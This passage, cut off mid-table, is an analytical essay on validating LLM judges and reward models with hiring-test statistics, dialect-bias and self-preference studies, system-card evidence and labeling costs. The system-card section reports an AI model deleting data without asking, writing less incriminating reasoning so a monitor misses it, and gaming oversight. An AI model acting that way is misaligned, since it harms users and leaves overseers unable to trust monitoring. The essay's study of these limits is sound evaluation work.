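The four-fifths rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and indicates adverse impact if the result is below 0.80. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

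The 0.80 threshold has no deep justification. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces it to California guidance from 1972 and cites an account that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. It was a rule of thumb for agencies with too few staff to run statistical tests. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim) notes that courts have generally not accepted the rule as the test of disparate impact and also consider statistical significance.

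The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If an employer tossed a coin for each of 40 applicants, 20 from each of two groups, one group's pass rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's nearly half the time. A significance test takes the number of applicants into account:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, p is the pass rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose the pass rates are 60% and 45%. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 2.12, and chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. With 20 in each group, z is 0.95, and chance would produce it about 34% of the time. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.75 in both cases. For very small groups, Fisher's exact test replaces this approximation with an exact count of the possible outcomes.

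Developers usually have the opposite problem, because a judge can score thousands of answers in an afternoon. With 10,000 answers in each group, the difference between pass rates of 90% and 89% is statistically significant, but it may not matter in practice. Under the EEOC's 2024 text of the Guidelines, a gap too small to break the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying.

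A high ratio of pass rates can also hide a serious gap. In another EEOC example, a rule against hiring people with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact. The situation is similar when a company uses a judge to block bad answers, because the judge passes most answers from every group.

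### When pass rates, measurement and prediction disagree

Unequal pass rates don't prove that a judge is biased, because one group's answers may really be worse. Measurement bias means that equally good answers get different scores depending on the group. Predictive bias means that the same score predicts different quality in different groups. Psychologists usually test for it by comparing slopes and intercepts, as with the nurses' test scores. Anne Cleary published this method in 1968, and one equation covers both comparisons:

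quality = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group).

The variable "group" is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so c is the difference between the groups' intercepts and d is the difference between their slopes. If either differs from zero, the scores have predictive bias.

A judge can have predictive bias without measurement bias, or the reverse. Suppose the health assistant's answers average 7 out of 10 in true quality when people write in standard English and 6 when they write in another dialect. Within each group, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores add random error with the same standard deviation. The judge scores both groups the same way, so it has no measurement bias.

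Half the variance in scores is now error, so the best estimate of an answer's quality is halfway between its score and its group's average. An answer that scores 8 has an expected quality of 7.5 if the question was in standard English and 7 if it was in the other dialect. The judge fails Cleary's test because the same score predicts different quality in the two groups. It would pass if it took a point off every answer to a question in the other dialect. An answer that used to score 9 would then score 8, and the expected quality of an answer scoring 8 would be 7.5 in both groups.

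| | Judge treats groups alike | Judge takes a point off group two |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates with a pass mark of 7 | 50% and 24% | 50% and 8% |
| Ratio | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Equal quality gets equal scores | Yes | No |
| Equal scores predict equal quality | No | Yes |

The judge on the left is clearly better, yet it fails both the four-fifths rule and Cleary's test. This is mainly because the assistant gives worse answers to people who write in the second dialect, so the company should improve those answers instead of adjusting the judge until the numbers match.

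Cleary's test also can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the doctors who supply the criterion.

### Who takes the applicant's place?

People whose own writing the judge scores, such as students submitting essays or people sending in résumés, are the closest match to job applicants. They pass or fail, and they are the ones a mistake harms, so the adverse-impact calculation fits them well.

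It fits users of an AI assistant much less well, because users don't pass or fail anything. A reward model harms them by picking worse answers to their questions, or by training the assistant to answer in a way they dislike. The company should compare how accurately the reward model ranks answers to each group's questions, and how good the trained assistant's answers are for each group.

Some users lose out even if the reward model predicts its annotators' preferences perfectly. Suppose 80% of annotators want blunt health advice and 20% want it gentle. A reward model that learned this split exactly would score the blunt answer 1.39 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. A policy that maximises the score would then give everyone the blunt answer, including users who want gentle advice. Christian and colleagues reported in 2026 that reward models also inherit value biases from pretraining,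 before they are trained on any preference labels.

A judge's errors can also disadvantage developers, as they can applicants, when a rival's model grades theirs. But if one developer's model wins 60% of its comparisons and another's wins 45%, the ratio of those rates, 0.75, may only show that the first model is better. Detecting bias requires comparing the judge's verdicts on answers of equal quality.

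Watkins and Chen object to applying the four-fifths rule in settings like these. They point out that even in civil rights law, the rule is rarely used outside employment, and that US fair-lending regulations don't mention it.

### Two studies of dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, leaving 1,843 pairs of answers, and translated each question and both answers into AAL using a set of rules. They checked whether the reward models still scored the better answer higher.

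All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) version. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model preferred an answer that gave out the PIN.

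The reward models' average error rate rose from about 22% to 26%, so they made nearly a fifth more mistakes. A developer who applied the four-fifths rule to their accuracies would still find no problem, since the lowest ratio for any of the 17 models is about 0.91.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores themselves. On the translated texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with moderate to large standardised differences of 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. The large gaps on the translated texts may therefore partly reflect awkward translation. AAL-speaking students had earlier rated the naturalness of one of the translation methods at only 3 out of 5. However, the human-written texts aren't typical of what a reward model scores either, because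 most were social media posts and the models scored them without a preceding question.

When the question was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 reward models preferred an answer in mainstream English to the same answer in AAL. Training on these scores would push an assistant towards mainstream English even when the user writes in AAL. This may not be a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used mainstream English, and they argue that AAL speakers should have a say in whether assistants use it.

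Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. She gave ten reward models reasoning problems in standard English and in AAL, always with the same correct answer, and measured how much the score changed. Eight of the ten had a significant average preference for one dialect, but the direction depended on the task:

| Task | Average score in standard English minus score in AAL |
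|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The differences were small compared with the spread of the scores. Their direction changed between tasks for every reward model, and one family's preference also reversed after instruction tuning, from +0.41 to −0.19.

Yang compared scores for two versions of a question, while training mostly depends on how a reward model ranks answers to the same question. If a reward model scores every answer to an AAL question 0.43 points lower, the ranking stays the same and training may hardly be affected. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is closer to what matters in training, because it checks whether the better of two answers still scores higher. Yang's result is good evidence that dialect affects reward models' scores, but weaker evidence that AAL speakers will get worse answers.

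Both studies give reasons not to rely on a single ratio of pass rates. Yang's four task differences average only about +0.06 because they partly cancel. Differences in pass rates can cancel completely. Suppose the health company's judge passes 80% of answers about medicines for standard English speakers and 60% for AAL speakers, while for questions about diet the figures are 60% and 80%. With equal numbers of each question, both groups have an overall pass rate of 70%, so the ratio is 1.0, even though dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75 for each topic. The higher pass rate on diet questions does not help an AAL speaker who asks about a drug interaction.

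The Guidelines have a similar weakness. If an employer's whole hiring process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't examine its separate parts. The health company should examine the parts, using the tasks from its job analysis, and report the size and direction of each gap with a confidence interval.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

Many studies have found that LLM judges favor their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. But a strong model may pick its own answer because it is better, and a weak model may pick its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the error.

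Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated preference from this second kind of error. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still voted for it. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, it is simply bad at judging those questions.

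When Llama 3.3 70B judged multiple-choice questions it had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer an average probability of 65%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, so at most 23 percentage points could be self-preference. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how judges treated other models' wrong answers removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer significant.

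The remaining tenth was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. On open-ended tasks, other LLMs judged which answer was better, so those results depend on a weak criterion. The control could also hide a preference for related models. If the replacement answer comes from a model in the judge's own family, a vote for it counts as ordinary error, even if the family's style caused the vote. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this family preference with judges that never score their own answers, and cites earlier work by Pombal and colleagues that found it in rubric-based grading.

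A label saying who produced an output can affect a judge's score more than the writing does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer so that differences in quality and style wouldn't confound the result. When judges didn't know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whoever had really made it. A developer whose model is scored by a rival's judge should therefore insist that the judge not see any model's name.

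### AI-written résumés

Self-preference has more obvious victims when people compete for jobs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools were common. They then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original.

After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. Each figure is the gap between the probability of a model choosing its own summary and that of it choosing the human one, so 82% means that GPT-4o would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Measured features can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also had people compare some of the pairs. The three models checked this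 way still tended to choose their own summary when people preferred the human one.

The evidence that models prefer their own text to other models' text is much weaker. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries by 12 to 16 points after the same adjustments, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of the comparisons that used human labels was significant, although they were too small to rule out a large effect. In one, the 95% confidence interval ran from −22% to 47%. Much of what looks like self-preference may therefore be a general preference for polished machine writing. Xu and colleagues could test this by having each judge compare the human summaries with another model's summaries, a control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used.

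LLM judges that screen résumés can disadvantage applicants who write their own. In simulated hiring rounds across 24 occupations, each judge chose four finalists from five human-written résumés and its own versions of the same five. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. If these percentages are relative, the human-written résumés were selected at 0.63 to 0.81 times the rate of the AI versions, which is below four-fifths in the occupations with the largest gaps. If they are percentage points, like the study's other figures, the gap is much larger.

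The four-fifths calculation works here because real applicants would win or lose interviews. But people who don't use AI aren't a protected group under American law, so an employer would also have to check whether non-users are more often older, poorer or less fluent in English. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

### Looking for a less adverse alternative

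Under the Guidelines, an employer choosing between tests that are "substantially equally valid" should use the one with less adverse impact. A validity study should look for such alternatives, including other ways of using the same test. This requirement also suits LLM judges, because a developer can try a new prompt, model or pass mark on saved answers within hours, while an employer might need years to compare two hiring tests.

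The search has to measure validity as well as bias. Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 30% by taking the majority vote of GPT-4o and two small Llama models. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have reduced it to about 41%. Random votes weaken all of a judge's preferences, including its preference for better résumés, which the comparison didn't measure. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its self-preference less, to 61%, but didn't add weaker judges.

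Suppose the health company tests three judges on 500 answers to questions in each dialect:

| Judge | Agreement with doctors, standard English | Agreement with doctors, AAL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% | 0.91 |
| B | 89% | 87% | 0.98 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

The company should choose B. The one-point difference between A and B in standard English is well within the margin of error, while B is clearly better for AAL speakers. C has the best ratio but is worse than B for everyone. If the company tried many versions before finding B, it should confirm the result on new answers.

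### Objections to comparing groups

In the dispute over the Guidelines, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to make decisions by race. A developer could do something similar by adding points to one group's answers until the pass rates matched. But choosing judge B over judge A makes judgments more accurate for the people judge A misjudged, without treating any user differently because of race. The objection is therefore much stronger against targeting equal pass rates than against checking for measurement bias.

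Raghavan and Kim also object to the target, for a different reason. A court uses the ratio to assess a test that an employer has already used. Once a developer optimises a model to reach 0.80, the developer can game the ratio, much like a reward. For instance, it could raise the ratio by passing a few more people from the lower-scoring group at random, without making the test any better at recognising ability. Raghavan and Kim recommend combining the ratio with other checks that a developer can run before release, when it has more information than a court would.

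Another difficulty is deciding how many groups to compare. A company that compares 20 groups at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent and no real differences exist. But comparing only broad groups can hide a disadvantage to a smaller group within them. The EEOC's guidance calls for comparing men with women and Black applicants with white applicants, but doesn't require a separate comparison for Black women.

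Comparing groups can also require sensitive information about users, such as their race, which a health company may have no good reason to collect. The company can test for dialect without this information by comparing two versions of the same question. AAL speakers could rewrite 200 real questions from the assistant's users in their own words, and doctors could confirm that both versions ask for the same advice. The company would then check whether the judge picks the better answer to each version, separately for questions about emergencies, medicines and everything else.

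## What evidence do developers publish today?

Before paying for its own studies, the health company might look at how large AI developers support the scores they publish. A developer usually releases a system card with a new model, reporting its results on tests of ability and safety. LLM judges grade many of those tests.

### Four graders in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes four results that depend on a judge:

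- **Health answers:** GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which doctors wrote the rubrics.
- **Severe misbehaviour:** how often a monitor flagged actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each took the next step in 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on real ones at OpenAI.
- **Realism:** how often a judge mistook the simulated work for the original record.
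- **Oversight gaming:** how often Astra acted on its guesses about grading or monitoring in a way that undermined a test result.

The table shows what the card gives alongside each result.

| | Health answers | Severe misbehaviour | Realism | Oversight gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's version | Not named | Not named | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Judge's prompt | Not shown | Severity levels described | Task described | Excerpt |
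| Use of the scores | Compare models | Forecast risk inside OpenAI | Check the simulation | Interpret other test results |
| Agreement with people, with an interval | Not given | Not given | Not needed, as the answer is known | Not given |
| Test on the outputs graded | Not given | Four flagged examples | Every pair has a known answer | Flagged examples |
| Group differences | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
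| Date for review | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI may have compared its monitor with human reviewers and kept the results private, or published them somewhere other than this card. The card also comes from only one company, so it doesn't show what Anthropic or Google publish.

The missing evidence matters most for severe misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's tasks and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. With so few flags, even a very accurate monitor could distort the comparison. If it wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 harmless tasks, it would produce about 16 false alarms for each model, nearly half of Astra's total. Removing them would increase the fall from 53% to 68%.

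Missed cases could have the opposite effect. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and elsewhere in the card it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in that reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 57, a fall of 38%. Astra may well be safer than Sol, but readers can't tell by how much without knowing how often the monitor misses each model's misbehaviour.

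The realism result has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how well the judge can spot simulations. The judge picked Astra's simulated work as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell the two apart. A judge that is bad at spotting simulations would also score near 50%, so OpenAI would strengthen the result by showing that the same judge can catch a crude one.

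OpenAI gives better evidence about length. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points from a model's HealthBench score for every 500 characters its average answer length exceeds 2,000, and adds points if the average is shorter. The older GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 to Astra's 56.9 before the adjustment, and 56.5 to Astra's 58.3 after it. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which readers can see because the card includes both sets of scores and the formula.

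The card also has a dated list of changes. On September 22, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. OpenAI also warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers shouldn't directly compare the scores with those in earlier cards. Rescoring a fixed set of anchor answers for each card would show how much of any change in scores came from the grader.

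For developers that release models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic do, reviewing a judge at every release makes more sense than a yearly review, which would be too slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than 11 weeks after the Astra card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and the company announced their successors on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

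### Benchmarks and an open reward model

The 2025 paper that introduced HealthBench includes some of what the card leaves out. It names GPT-4.1 as the grader, gives the grading prompt and compares the grader's verdicts with doctors'. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it failed. This evidence is useful, but it comes from answers that models wrote in 2025 or earlier. Someone relying on Astra's score would still need to know whether GPT-4.1 graded it and how well the grader handles Astra's answers.

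Arena-Hard Auto's developers published their judge's prompt and, in 2024, reported a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark's results and Chatbot Arena's ranking of models. The correlation supports using the benchmark to rank models, as its developers intended, but not using its judge to choose between answers.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight open reward models released in 2025, comes with results on seven public benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can pick the better answer from a set of finished ones, which is closer to its use in best-of-N selection than to its use in training. However, anyone can download and keep an open reward model, so the health company could repeat the developers' tests on the same version years later.

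### Four assumptions about judges

Developers' habits partly reflect the research that popularized LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed widely cited papers on these judges and identified four assumptions that researchers had made without enough scrutiny: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale and that they save money. Their position paper is based on a selective reading of the research, so it doesn't measure how many developers hold these views.

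Researchers had mostly justified using judges in place of people by correlating judges' scores with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may be poor. They cite a review of 20 years of human evaluations, which found that researchers often gave annotators vague instructions or left criteria undefined. They also cite evidence that a judge's correlation with people can look artificially high when the people are unsure. Guerdan and colleagues, in their work on forced choices, and Lyu and Thompson, in their comparison with workers' ratings, have since directly tested the assumption that judges can replace people.

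The second assumption, that judges are capable, means that they follow instructions, explain their verdicts, stay consistent under irrelevant changes and have enough expertise. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that judges often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. Researchers have since tested consistency more thoroughly than expertise. Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges detect relevant changes, but for only one quality.

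Researchers also favored judges because human annotation is slow to expand. Judges produce verdicts quickly, but Kohli's and Messing's results show that information grows more slowly than the number of verdicts. For reward models, overoptimisation also limits scale.

The claim that LLM judges save money has had the least testing. Early papers compared the price of GPT-4 with that of crowdworkers, but left out the cost of checking the judge and of acting on its mistakes. In Lyu and Thompson's data, adding judge scores could improve precision at most about as much as collecting 9% more human ratings, so judges would have replaced few of the workers. Their task was difficult for judges, and the saving could be much larger on other tasks.

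### What test scorers already do

Organisations that run exams have faced a similar problem for decades, because they use software to score essays and short answers. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes how validity evidence should change when a language model does the scoring. The paper comes from ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL.

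Older scoring software measures features of an essay that experts have chosen, such as its grammar or organisation, and combines them to predict human ratings. The experts can link each feature to the rubric. A prompted language model offers no such link, and unless someone trains it on human ratings, nothing ties its scores to how people score. Casabianca and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence about language models than about older software:

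| | Human raters | Older scoring software | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of scorer | Record of raters' expertise | Reasons for choosing the software and features | Reasons for choosing the model |
| Link to the rubric | Training, sample essays and a qualifying test | Link between features and rubric | Record of prompts, examples and any fine-tuning |
| Accuracy and consistency | Agreement between raters, and checks on accuracy | Agreement with people, at first and during use | The same, plus repeat scoring over time and its effect on the reliability of reported scores |

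They also recommend checking that scores correlate moderately with results on the rest of the test, and having experts review responses at every score level. That review could show, for example, that a judge's middle scores are sensible but that it gives top scores to polished responses that make no sense.

Casabianca and colleagues also recommend checking whether the model's written reasons match what the test is meant to measure. This can expose a judge whose stated reasons show that it rewards the wrong thing, but plausible reasons are weaker evidence, since the model may not have used them to reach its score. They caution that explanations of a model's scores aren't always useful and need their own evaluation.

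One of the statistics they describe, PRMSE, measures how well a machine predicts human scores after removing the raters' random errors. Suppose single ratings of an essay have a variance of 1.0, and essays scored by two people show that 0.3 of this is rater error. The machine's scores differ from single ratings by an average squared error of 0.5. Subtracting the rater error leaves 0.2, compared with a true variance of 0.7, so

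PRMSE = 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71.

Without the adjustment, the figure would be 1 − 0.5/1.0 = 0.50. The health company could calculate PRMSE by having a second doctor rate some of the answers. Like the corrections used in hiring, PRMSE would be misleading if the judge shared the first doctor's idiosyncrasies.

Testing organisations keep checking accuracy after scoring begins. ETS's guidance on human raters suggests mixing in responses that experts have already scored. A developer could check a judge the same way by hiding 50 doctor-scored answers in every evaluation.

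When no human ratings are available, Casabianca and colleagues suggest combining AI scores from several sources to cover more of what the test should measure. This makes sense if one source assesses grammar and another assesses argument, but two similar chat models with the same prompt would add much less coverage.

Exam scoring is a good precedent for LLM judges that grade finished answers, since both involve a rubric, a set of responses and a scorer whose standards may drift. It is a weaker precedent for reward models, because students don't adapt to the scorer the way a policy does in training.

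### What laws and official guidance ask for

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, evaluations should have "high scientific and technical rigour". They should be reproducible and have both internal validity (results reflect what happened in the test, not faults in the method) and external validity (results are informative about behaviour outside the test). A badly designed judge could undermine all three, but the Code has no separate list of evidence for judges.

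The Code also asks signatories to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The Office could check the judge by grading these samples itself. But if the judge were wrong about 10% of outputs, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of its mistakes.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet these requirements without naming any LLM judge it used or reporting the judge's error rate.

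The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring such information. Under that version, developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, which would be difficult without a judge's version and prompt. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that made it more like California's law.

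The most relevant official guidance may be the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, evaluate how well their measurement methods work, and regularly reassess whether their metrics are appropriate. A company that applied this to an LLM judge would have to check the judge and plan to check it again. But the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy. Unlike the Uniform Guidelines for hiring tests, it also doesn't itemise the evidence needed.

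In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a statistical model that can do some of this checking. It estimates how scores depend on the grader, the length of the answer and the model that wrote it, in the same analysis that compares the models. A developer could use it to report a judge's apparent biases next to the results they affect. It is a research method, and developers are not required to use it.

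## What would it cost to require more evidence?

Most of the cost of checking a judge is paying people to supply the correct answers, because the judge's verdicts are very cheap. It costs far more to check whether a reward model's test scores predict the results of training, because each data point requires a training run.

### Doctors' time and judges' calls

Prices for expert labels vary widely. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six doctors $25 an hour to rate answers to patients' questions. A doctor took about four minutes to rate a whole answer, at a cost of about $1.70. Rating six of its sentences separately took nearly twice as long, but rating three gave similar results with half the effort of rating six. *ProMedical* (2026) paid doctors $4 per item to label data. The oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* (2025) cost $500 an hour and spent 46.5 minutes on each patient's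 notes, or about $390 a case. Mercor, which hires experts to grade AI systems' work, advertises average pay of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026).

If the health company pays doctors $90 an hour and each rating takes four minutes, a rating costs $6. The company should usually pay for two ratings per answer, because doctors often disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026), pairs of doctors who checked answers against a rubric gave the same verdict on only 75.6% of items. A labeled answer therefore costs about $12, plus the cost of settling disagreements.

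Hisada and colleagues paid between $0.00084 and $0.00586 per verdict for commercial judges. At those prices, the health company could score 1,000 answers on four qualities, with three wordings and three repetitions of each, for between $30 and $210. The researchers spent $15 on fees to compare candidate judges with the doctors' labels, and about 860,000 yen on the doctors. Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive judge, matched the doctors' labels no better than a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers ran themselves.

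### How many cases a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For a correlation of 0.30, z is 0.31 and n is 85. The same formula applies whether the cases are answers or reward models, but the bills are very different:

| True correlation | Cases needed | Cost if each case is a labeled answer | Cost if each case is a training run |
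|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 | $1,020 | $1.6 million |
| 0.50 | 29 | $350 | $550,000 |
| 0.70 | 14 | $170 | $265,000 |

The last column assumes $18,900 per run, a figure explained below.

With 85 cases, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.48, so a study of that size can show that the correlation is probably above zero, but little more. Narrowing the interval to about 0.10 on either side takes roughly 320 cases, or $3,800 of doctors' time. The cases also have to be independent. Four answers to the same question tend to be good or bad together, so 85 answers to 21 questions provide less information than 85 answers to different questions.

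Comparing groups costs more because the differences are often small. Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in its judge's accuracy from 78% to 74%, about the size of the dialect gap that Mire and colleagues found. With separate questions from each group, it needs about 1,800 labeled answers per group, which would cost $43,000. It needs far fewer questions if it tests each one in both dialects. If switching dialect changes whether the judge is right on 12% of questions, about 590 questions are enough, and the labels cost about $14,000. The company would also have to pay people to rewrite the questions.

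### Training runs

In October 2026, renting an H100, a chip widely used for training, cost $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Training one policy in *RLBFF* (2025) took 864 hours on a machine with eight of these chips, which would cost about $18,900 at the lower price. Training an ordinary reward model took 24 to 30 hours on the same kind of machine, which would cost less than $700. Testing a reward model by training a policy with it can therefore cost far more than training the reward model itself.

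This explains why Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N selection but only 17 in training. Seventeen models are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.64, but a weaker one could easily go undetected.

Small policies and short runs reduce the cost. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) completed 54 runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in 770 GPU-hours, worth about $2,100. But the runs used only nine reward models, each with six starting policies, so they aren't 54 independent tests of reward models. Nobody knows how well results from such a small policy predict those from a large one.

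Wang and colleagues also found a way to forecast some effects without training. They have the current policy write several answers to each question and score them with the old and new reward models. If Δr is the new score minus the old one and f is some feature of the answers, such as length, then

expected change in f ≈ κ × average covariance of f and Δr within a question,

where κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. Suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The covariance is positive, so the policy should start writing longer answers.

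The researchers fixed their forecasts before training, and got the direction right for all 20 changes in formatting and content on which the forecasts agreed across starting policies. The same method also ranked edits to the reward model by how much they would widen the gap between its scores and those of stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, that ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual one. By step 200 it had reversed for the edits the researchers designed, although it held for three real upgrades. A company could use such forecasts to discard bad reward models cheaply, but it would still have to check the policy during training.

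### Combining a few labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels a company needs to estimate an average. The judge scores a large set of answers, and doctors label a small random sample that the judge has also scored. The company uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error and then corrects the judge's overall figure:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (doctors' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample).

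Suppose doctors rate 400 answers and accept 280 of them, or 70%. The judge passes 266 of those 280 and 42 of the 120 that the doctors reject, so its pass rate on the sample is 77%. It passes 78% of 10,000 other answers. The corrected estimate of the share of those 10,000 that doctors would accept is 78% + (70% − 77%) = 71%.

The variance of this estimate is approximately

variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000 + variance of (doctors' verdict − judge's verdict) / 400.

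That gives a 95% margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the doctors' ratings alone. Without the judge, the company would need about 590 labels to achieve this precision. Giving the correction a weight of 0.68, the best value here, instead of full weight shrinks the margin to 3.4 points, which would take about 680 labels without the judge. At $12 per label, the judge has saved the company about $3,300.

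A company might instead correct the judge's pass rate using its error rates, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests. Here the judge passes 95% of good answers and rejects 65% of bad ones, so its 78% pass rate becomes (0.78 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.65 − 1), or about 72%. But the margin of error is 5.4 points, which is wider than it would be without the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

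Both methods need a random sample. If doctors label only the answers that users complain about, the correction will apply to those answers and not to ordinary traffic.

### The limit on what a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives the largest share of labels a judge can save. Even with unlimited free verdicts, that share is at most ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.43, so the judge could save at most 43% of the labels.

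Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. If b is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and a is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct, then

if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, ρ² ≤ 0.5.

A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half the labels. For example, suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable and the judge grades 90% of all the answers correctly. The judge's mistakes are then as common as the bad answers it is meant to catch. If it flags every bad answer and an equal number of good ones, it can save 44% of the labels. If it misses half the bad answers and wrongly flags one good answer for each bad one it misses, it can save only 20%.

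The same judge also becomes less useful as the assistant improves. Suppose it continues to pass 95% of good answers and reject 65% of bad ones:

| Share of answers acceptable | Judge's accuracy | Most labels it can save |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86% | 43% |
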